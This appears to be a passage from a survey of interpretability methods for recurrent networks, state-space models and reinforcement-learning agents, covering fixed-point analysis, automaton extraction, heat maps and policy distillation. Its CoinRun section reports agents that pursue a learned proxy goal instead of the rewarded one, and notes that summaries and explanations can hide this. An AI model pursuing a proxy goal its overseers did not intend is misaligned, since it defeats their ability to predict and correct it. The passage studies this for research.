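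Sussillo and Barak then analysed a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. The program found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddle points with a single unstable direction. To check what the saddle points did, they gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit. The state came closer and closer to a saddle point until it crossed to the new attractor. They had deliberately chosen simple tasks, and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

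Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to four types of recurrent network, trained on three sets of reviews to judge whether a review is positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state, and about 500 approximate fixed points lay along a line. Words such as "great" push the state towards one end of the line, words such as "bad" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The position on the line is a running score of positive and negative words. Nearly all the networks used this mechanism, whatever their type.

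Near a fixed point, a linear approximation shows how long the network remembers a word. In certain directions of the state, each step multiplies the word's effect by a factor λ, so the effect fades over a period of roughly

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

words. In the slowest direction τ is about 1,000, so a word at the start of an average review of 175 words still has 84% of its effect at the end. In the next two directions τ is about 100, which leaves 17%. The other directions fade faster still.

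This account is accurate enough to show what the network does, but not to replace it. The approximation is off by about 10% after one word, and the errors accumulate, so over whole reviews it classifies much worse than the LSTM. A running score also ignores word order, and would count "not bad" as negative. On Yelp, the gated networks beat a simple word-count model by about two percentage points, a difference the running score alone may not explain. On IMDB film reviews, the word-count model was more accurate than all four networks.

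*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied word order with an invented task, in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network still had its line of fixed points, but it also had other directions in which the effects of "extremely" and "not" faded after a few words. With more than two classes, the attractors form a shape with one corner per class, such as a triangle for three, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) acknowledges that fully understanding how recurrent networks behave remains an open problem.

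### Turning a network into an automaton

A finite automaton is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. People can follow a small one on a diagram. The two-unit network is easy to convert into an automaton because it only visits the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Both (0, 0) and (2, 1) give u − 2v = 0, so they lead to the same outputs whatever comes next, and a person can merge them. This leaves two states, "even" and "odd", and the automaton switches between them only when it reads a 1.

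Van Rossem and Saxe trained their 100-unit network only on sequences of up to ten symbols and extracted automata in this way throughout training. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every sequence. Once the network fitted its training data, states merged until only a finite number remained, and the network then gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same future outputs. The researchers explain the merging by the network's smoothness. If two sequences require the same outputs from then on, moving one state closer to the other is a quick way to correct its output.

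Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use an algorithm called L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton by testing the network on chosen sequences. Suppose that a network accepts any sequence of zeros and ones that does not contain 000:

1. The program runs the network on the empty sequence, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so the first automaton has a single state and accepts everything.
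2. A comparison with the network produces a counterexample, 000, which the network rejects.
3. The program looks for continuations that distinguish sequences it had treated alike. The network accepts 00, but rejects it as a continuation of 0, so the empty sequence and 0 need separate states. In the same way, adding another 0 distinguishes 0 from 00.
4. The new automaton has four states, for no zeros at the end of the sequence, one zero, two zeros, and a 000 somewhere in it. The comparison finds no more counterexamples, and the program stops.

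The comparison is the difficult part because there are infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the possible hidden states into regions, starting with one. When the two automata classify a sequence differently, the program runs the network on it. If the network's result differs from the first automaton's, the sequence is a counterexample; if it differs from the second's, the program splits one of the second automaton's regions. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but the network may still differ from both automata even when their results match.

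The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, including the one above. The researchers also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and the method recovered exactly the right automaton from 36 of the networks.

The method works less well when no small automaton matches the network. To check that every opening bracket has a closing one, an automaton needs a separate state for each level of nesting, so no finite automaton can handle every depth. On a network trained for this task, the program added one more level after each counterexample. It stopped at eight levels, with an automaton that agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training sequences. Before stopping, it also found an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepted, even though the network had classified all of its more than 44,000 training examples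 correctly.

The method failed on a network that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on both its training and its test data. Within seconds, the program found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The program then built an automaton with 134 states that was hardly better than chance on the training data, and ran out of time while refining it. The network had apparently learned a much more complicated rule than the task required. The counterexamples were still useful because they revealed errors that had not shown up on the test data.

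L* also needs a limited set of input symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends automaton extraction to very large or infinite sets, such as lists of decimal numbers. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) makes extraction easier by changing how the network is trained, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

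### The dispute over attention weights

Some recurrent networks base their output on a weighted average of all their hidden states. A large "attention weight" does not necessarily mean that the word at that position is important, partly because each hidden state mixes that word with others. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that these weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without a network that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such networks and found that alternative weights do exist, though they differ less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. The alternatives were also mostly less useful to a simple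 model that reads each word in isolation. On film reviews, that model scored 0.905 (on a scale up to 1) with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but they do not faithfully describe how the network reached its prediction. One practical check is to remove the sentences with the largest weights and see whether the prediction changes, as *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does for court cases.

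### State-space models

Most large language models are transformers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones. State-space models such as Mamba instead compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which makes long texts cheaper to process. Interpretability research still concentrates on transformers, as *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes. In the notation of *Sequential Token Merging* (2025), the update is

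hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The state is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, because there is no nonlinearity between one state and the next. If A is always ½ and B is always 1, the inputs 4, 2 and 6 produce the states 4, 4 and 8, and the last is ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 + 6. A person can read off how much each input contributes, which is impossible in general for an LSTM. In Mamba, however, A, B and C depend on the input. Mamba also has many layers, and the inputs to later layers already mix information from several tokens.

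A gate called Δ determines how much of its old state Mamba keeps at each step. The share is exp(ΔA), where A is a fixed negative number. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the state and a Δ of 3 keeps only 5%. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that this makes Mamba easier to inspect than a transformer, because anyone can read Δ directly at every step. But Δ doesn't show what the state contains, which is harder to read. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied models that read key-value pairs and later have to give the value for a key. The raw state showed no clear pattern, but converting it back into the model's vocabulary produced a readable table of keys and their values.

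Some newer models keep their memory in a table of numbers, and each token adds to it the product of a key and a value. For example, the key (1, 0) with the value (3, 5) writes 3 and 5 into the first row, and the key (0, 1) with the value (2, 7) writes 2 and 7 into the second. Reading the table with (1, 0) then returns (3, 5). In practice the keys overlap, so a read returns a mix of several values.

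Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained a sparse autoencoder to describe such writes in a small Qwen3.5 language model. One learned pattern appears next to the numerals in lists, and another on parts of newly introduced names. Young tested the patterns by replacing individual writes from the model with the best-matching pattern. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the replacement changed the model's output less than deleting the write did.

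In one layer the typical change was 0.40 with the replacement and 1.09 with deletion. In another it was 2.07 and 2.82, so the replacement did better than deletion but still lost much of the write's effect. Fewer than 1% of the patterns reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, so it is doubtful that they are the model's own building blocks. The replacement test also did no better than chance on a larger Qwen model.

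Researchers have also recently applied fixed-point analysis to "looped" language models, which pass their state through the same layers many times before producing a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that the state often settles into a regular cycle, in which each layer has its own fixed point and an attention pattern that stops changing. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% per pass, and finds that later tokens can settle before earlier ones. These results show when further passes stop making much difference, but not what the settled state represents.

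## Reinforcement-learning agents: behaviour learned from reward

Each action a reinforcement-learning agent takes affects what it observes next, so the agent helps to produce its own input sequence, whereas a recurrent network's input sequence usually comes from elsewhere.

### States, actions and values

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the standard set-up. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a position in a maze or a screen in a video game. It chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

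The value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An algorithm called Q-learning estimates these values by trial and error. After each step it makes the update

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction.

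In a small example, an agent has three states: a start, a corridor and an exit, which ends the run. From the start, it can take a side door straight to the exit for a reward of 4, or enter the corridor for no reward. From the corridor, it can only walk to the exit, for a reward of 10. All values begin at 0, α is ½ and γ is 0.9.

| Run | Route | Q(start, side door) | Q(start, corridor) | Q(corridor, walk on) |
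|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | side door | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | corridor | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | corridor | 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 4 | corridor | 2 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

In run 2 the agent earns 10, but the value of entering the corridor stays at 0 because the agent updated it before reaching the exit. In run 3 that value rises to ½ × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25 and exceeds the side door's value. After many runs of both routes, the three values approach 4, 9 and 10. The agent has to try some actions at random, because after run 2 the side door still had the higher value.

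Anyone can read the policy off this table. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate the values or produce the policy directly.

### Harder than a classifier with the same network

The network that plays an Atari game can have the same design as one that sorts photographs, and it is no easier to interpret. But Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that a single move in a game has no correct label, unlike a photograph of a cat. A user therefore cannot check an explanation by asking whether the move was right. The reason for a move may also lie many steps ahead. Entering the corridor earns nothing, and a user cannot find the reward of 10 at the other end by analysing the start state alone.

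Even someone who has the complete policy cannot compute an agent's later actions without knowing which states it will meet (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The agent's own actions affect those states, so a wrong turn may lead it into situations that never came up in training, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture does not change the next picture.

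A classifier's training labels at least show what it was meant to learn for each example. An agent's reward is less specific, because the agent can earn the same reward in training by pursuing any of several different goals.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the reward.

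They made the distinction precise by comparing two accounts of the agent's path τ. One probability, p_agt(τ), averages over agents that each pursue some goal. The other, p_dev(τ), averages over "devices" that react in a fixed way to whatever is in front of them. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

On a small grid, the researchers constructed paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of the probability of these paths was 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices, so pursuit of a goal explained them far better. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so devices explained them slightly better. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, and the researchers concede that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

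Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent may hit the coin by accident on its way past. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

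This behaviour fits two goals, moving right and reaching the wall, so Langosco's group built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Someone who took the critic's values as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

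The same effect occurs in tasks without coins. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could handle coins placed anywhere. Both fixes work only if the designer already suspects that position is the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead chooses training levels by regret, which measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. A readable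 policy can also expose the flaw before any test, as a decision tree does for a simple grid world in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

### What the explanations are about

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and sorted them by whether they explain one action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. Some papers count in more than one row of this table.

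| Target | Kind of explanation | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | A policy in readable form, such as a tree or program | 88 |
| Whole policy | A readable description of states, rewards or transitions | 49 |
| Whole policy | A summary of behaviour | 29 |
| Whole policy | Visual analysis | 10 |
| Sequence | All kinds | 13 |
| One action | Importance of parts of the state | 54 |
| One action | Expected outcomes | 31 |

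Researchers pay the least attention to sequences of actions, although agents are hard to explain in large part because one action depends on later ones. Researchers also do little to find out which methods work best. Of the 238 papers that deal directly with explaining agents, only 55 compare how well their method explains with how well another does.

### Splitting the reward

A Q-value shows how good an action is but not what is good about it. Reward decomposition, which Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed as an explanation in 2019, splits the reward into named components and learns a separate value for each:

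Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c runs over the components. Suppose a delivery robot takes a detour instead of the direct path:

| Component | Detour | Direct path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the parcel | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Avoiding damage | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Saving battery | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Not disturbing pedestrians | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The last column is a "reward difference explanation". A shorter version, the "minimal sufficient explanation", gives the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 3, and avoiding damage outweighs them by itself, so the explanation can leave out the pedestrians.

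The designer has to choose the reward components before training, so the method cannot explain an existing agent that learned from a single undivided reward. Splitting the reward may reduce performance only slightly. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that learning with split rewards was comparable to ordinary learning in a driving environment.

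The names of the components describe the reward, so they can mislead if the agent has learned something else. In CoinRun the coin is the only component, so a decomposition would label all of the critic's value "coin", even though the critic had attached that value to the wall. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, adds that users need further steps before they can act on such explanations.

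The components also don't show when the rewards will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that predicts the expected outcome separately for each future step. For the three-state agent, the value of 9 for entering the corridor would become "nothing at the first step, 10 at the second". The method can also make these predictions for actions the agent did not choose, so a user can compare the expected outcomes.

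### A screen that would have changed the action

A counterfactual state explains why the agent did one thing and not another. It is as close as possible to the real state, but the agent would have acted differently in it. In one example from the game Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but would have moved right if one enemy had been missing.

Changing pixels until the action flips tends to produce noise, or a picture that looks the same as before. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, therefore train additional networks to draw plausible screens:

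1. An encoder compresses a screen into 16 numbers. Its training penalises any information from which another network could work out the agent's action probabilities.
2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from those 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Whatever the encoder left out, the generator has to infer from the probabilities.
3. For the screen in question, a program starts from z₀, a compressed form of the agent's internal activations, and looks for a nearby point z at which the other action, a′, is likely. It minimises

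   (distance from z to z₀)² + log(1 − probability of a′ at z).

4. The generator draws a new screen from the original 16 numbers and the action probabilities at z.

Raising the probability of a′ from 10% to 90% lowers the second term by about 2.2, so the program will accept a squared distance of up to 2.2 to achieve it.

In a user study, these pictures helped people identify an agent that could not see its own ship. But the pictures can also be obviously wrong. Saulières reproduces a comparison from the game Ms. Pacman, with pictures meant to show when the agent would move left instead of right. The picture from Olson's method leaves out Ms. Pacman, whereas a newer method shows part of her. Even a flawless picture may show a situation that the agent could never reach from its current one. Only five of the works in Saulières's survey use counterfactual states, and one of them looks specifically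 for states that the agent could reach by its own actions. Olson and colleagues also point out that their method does not explain a policy's long-term effects.

### Testing the stories told about heat maps

Heat maps are much more common, with 32 works in the same survey. They work for agents much as they do for image classifiers. One type blurs a small part of the screen and measures how much the network's output changes. People then tend to explain the agent's behaviour by the parts of the screen that the map highlights.

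Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used such maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations with a version of the Atari games that let them move objects. They reasoned that if an agent had learned to respond to an object, the highlighted area of the map should follow that object when it moved.

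In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them. The saliency map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. When the researchers shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included, the highlighting grew stronger if the wall moved right and weaker if it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

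In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score almost as much as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected how well the agent played, often because it died early. However, the strength of the highlighting on the score hardly changed, and it was only weakly related to the loss of reward. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it could not show how.

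People looking at heat maps of an agent playing Amidar saw a pattern that was not there. Enemies seemed to light up when they came close, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's heat and its distance from the agent was weak, and its direction differed from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation practically vanished, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.04.

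These tests show that even a plausible explanation of this kind needs to be checked by experiment, although they cover only one type of agent in two games and do not show that every such explanation is false. Atrey's group therefore recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. The CoinRun study used its heat maps this way. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers could not rule out from the maps that the coin also mattered. The researchers learned more by comparing the critic's values with and without a coin, and by letting the agent through the wall.

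Heat maps remained popular, and Saulières lists new methods for drawing them that date from as late as 2024. Towers and colleagues asked people to pick a Ms. Pacman agent's goal from four options. Those who saw heat maps were right 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Sequences and selected moments

To show what would have happened after a different action in a sequence, a program can change that action, let the agent's policy continue from there, and compare the rewards. For the three-state agent, replacing "corridor" with "side door" gives a reward of 4 instead of 10. This method takes the later steps into account, but it requires a simulator or a good model of the environment. Another approach trains a model to predict an episode's final result and mark the steps that mattered most, such as the moments that lost a game of Pong.

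Watching an agent for hours would show a person much of its policy, but most of those hours are dull. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, selects short clips around important moments. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of a state's importance as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the best and the worst action. For the trained three-state agent, the start has an importance of 9 − 4 = 5. The corridor has an importance of 0, because only one action is possible there.

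As the agent plays, the program keeps a fixed number of the most important moments. Suppose it has room for two and the agent reaches states with importances of 3, 8, 5 and 7, in that order. The program keeps the 3 and the 8, replaces the 3 with the 5, and then replaces the 5 with the 7. If the states scored 8 and 7 are both narrow escapes from the same ghost, the user learns little from the second clip. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary instead of the least important one. It would compare the 7 with the 8, discard the 7 because it is less important, and keep the 5.

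A summary of this kind can make a weak agent look better than it is. *I Don't Think So* (2021) observes that different agents tend to have the same important states. If they act alike in those states, their summaries look alike, even when one agent is far better overall. The paper proposes showing the moments at which two agents disagree. Other work chooses moments by different criteria, and *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues for using criteria beyond differences in value.

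The summary can also mislead when the agent has learned the wrong goal, because the importance score comes from the agent's own values. If those values don't depend on the coin, running past it may not count as an important moment, and the summary may leave out the clip that would alert a user.

### Predicting what an agent will do next

People can learn to anticipate an agent from enough examples, but *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites evidence that some behaviour never becomes fully predictable to them. Researchers have studied programs as predictors more thoroughly than people. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024), language models predicted an agent's next action from its recent history. They were right more than 75% of the time in MountainCar, a simple driving task with three possible actions. A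 longer history improved the predictions only up to a point, and sometimes made them worse.

Chung and colleagues tested how much information about an agent's internals helps to predict its actions. They trained four kinds of agent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through possible futures before it moves, accuracy was 40% when the network was given only the current state and action, and 87% when it was also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would be about 83% and 97%, respectively.

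The other agents included DRC, a recurrent network that behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA, which does not plan. Their activations improved the predictions only moderately. Chung's group could not tell whether the activations contained plans or were simply easier to learn from than the raw screen.

Running DRC and IMPALA in a learned model of the game gave even more accurate predictions, better than those from MuZero's plans. This depended on a good model. When the researchers made the model too small, added random failures to the agent's moves or blurred its position, predictions from simulation generally suffered more than predictions from plans. This is because an agent in a poor simulation meets strange states and behaves unusually in them.

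The researchers also painted a random floor tile blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help at all, probably because the tile did not affect the reward and the networks did not represent it. Someone who looks inside an agent for signs of a side effect that the reward leaves out may therefore find none.

Similar work now covers language models. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained a simple linear predictor on a model's activations at the end of each sentence of its reasoning. The predictor's estimates of the probability of later behaviours were not exact, but they were much better than a guess based on the average.

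All of these predictions can be made without knowing the agent's goal. On CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same moves, so predicting every move correctly there would not show which goal the agent has. Researchers disagree about whether a goal can be read from the network itself. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly. But its networks were simple classifiers, and it examined their weights, not their activations in a particular situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined activations and recovered an agent's position, the location of its goal and several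 of its planned moves. Finding a location is still weaker than finding a goal, because an agent could represent where the coin is and run past it.

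## Rewriting an agent's policy as a tree or program, and finding its plans inside the network

One way to explain an agent is to put its policy into a form that people can read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers 54 works in which the agent learns a readable policy from the start and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an existing agent. Half of these surrogates are decision trees. Other researchers leave the network unchanged and look for the agent's upcoming moves in its activations.

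### Why a copied policy drifts

The simplest way to make such a surrogate is to record which action the agent takes in each state and train a tree on the records. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. The same method works for a forest's predictions, but a tree that copies an agent also has to act, and its actions determine which states it encounters.

Suppose an agent drives so well that it never leaves the middle of its lane. Every record of its driving then pairs "middle of the lane" with "straight on", so a tree trained on those records learns only to go straight. If a gust of wind pushes the car to the left, the agent steers back, but the tree has no example of this and drives off the road. A tree that is right in 99% of states but cannot recover from a mistake has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps.

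An algorithm called DAgger collects examples in the states that the tree itself reaches. It lets the tree act, asks the trained agent what it would have done in each state, and trains the next tree on all the examples so far. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed from DAgger, also gives more weight to states in which a mistake is costly:

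1. Let the trained agent play some episodes, record its action in each state, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree play, and ask the trained agent for the right action in every state the tree reaches. Add these examples to the collection.
3. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a new tree to this set and go back to step 2.
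5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the trained agent expects from s, and the minimum is the value of the worst action there. For an agent that always picks the action with the highest value, this is the same measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. If the collection has 990 states on an open road with a weight of 1 and ten at the edge of a cliff with a weight of 100, the cliff makes up 1% of the collection but about half of the new training set.

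Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting matching actions is not enough to judge a copy of an agent's policy. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A door near the left end leads to a large reward, and the right end has a reward almost as large. The trained agent walks left and takes the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with the agent at every step but one, yet misses the door and earns nothing, while a copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

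They also prove that, over an episode of T steps, the copy's total reward is at most about T × ε lower than the trained agent's, where ε is the copy's average weighted error in training. The bound for DAgger is u × T × ε, where ε is unweighted and u is the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause. If one mistake can lose all later rewards, as when a balanced pole falls over, u grows with T.

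### From three nodes to nearly ten thousand

The sizes of VIPER's trees vary enormously with the task. The counts below include both tests and leaves.

| Task | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated half-cheetah run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first tree has one test and two leaves, so anyone can memorise it. The Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves, or 769 nodes. In Bastani and colleagues' comparison, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to get the same perfect score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459, so most of the Pong tree serves to win the last point. The trees in this comparison had at most 16 levels, so choosing a move takes at most 16 tests.

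Bastani's group wanted trees mainly because other programs can check them. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in test games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers found the bad decision in the tree, added one test at the top, and then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses. The original network did not fail from that position, so the fault came from converting it into a tree. The proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants its guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network.

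Some trees are so large that they are practical only for formal verification. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

### Policies as short programs

A policy can also be a piece of code. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the program computes

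left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

and takes the action with the highest total. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the car is rolling to the right, the totals are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, and the program pushes right. At v = −0.02 they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it pushes left. After trying a few more values, a person can replace the nine numbers with a rule of thumb, which is to push the way the car is already rolling.

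Longer programs need more structure, and researchers usually search for them in a small language made for the purpose. Such languages need careful design and limit what a policy can express, according to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025). Still, *DiPRL* (2026) found strong policies in a language whose only control structure is "if-else". *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of 4 because people struggle with large ones, although deeper programs can perform better.

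Language models can now write the program directly. In *Code to Control* (2026), their programs outscored PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on all six Atari games after 100,000 steps of training, a small amount for Atari. These programs are new agents, however, and do not explain an existing one.

### What recent comparisons found

Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 small copies of trained agents: linear models, trees, and networks with up to two layers of 16 units. They rewrote each copy as plain Python without loops or array operations. They measured how long each program took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the length of one computation, and how many bytes it occupied, as a stand-in for the size of the whole model. Lipton distinguishes these as two senses of simulatability.

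Copies trained with DAgger did better than those trained by behaviour cloning. On simple control tasks they almost always matched the original agents, but on simulated robots and Atari games they fell short on average. No type of model was best on every task. A small network gave the best compromise between reward and readability for landing a spacecraft, while a tree did for Pong. None of the copies could solve Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input variables, though a larger tree than those tested might have. The measurements also come from a computer, which processes obscure and familiar variables equally fast, so they don't capture the extra time a person might need to understand an obscure one.

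Ringer and Tokic's *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves. On the half-cheetah task, the tree scored 5,023 and the network that taught it scored 8,898. On a walking task, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917. In one version of the landing task, the tree outscored the network, 233 to 149.

They then pruned the trees by removing the branches that the policy used least, replaying the task, and restoring any branch whose removal lowered the reward too much. Some rarely used branches were crucial, which is the same problem that VIPER's weights address. On another version of the landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237 and one with 32 leaves scored 206, but trees with about 120 leaves scored only around 150. The scores varied so much from one landing to the next that these differences are hard to interpret, but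 most of the large tree was clearly unnecessary.

Other methods make each part of the policy slightly more complicated so that fewer parts are needed. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses tests that combine variables, such as whether the ball is higher than the paddle, and reports programs that match the original agents and that people can edit. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, warn that such tests can be harder to read than simple thresholds. They instead divide the states into cells, each with its own linear formula, and add cells where a formula chooses bad actions according to the original agent's value estimates.

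### Readable tests on unreadable features

Nearly all of these results depend on readable inputs. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, although the network it copied played from images. Kohler's group used lists of the objects on the screen. For an agent that receives only pixels, someone has to supply these variables or a network has to compute them.

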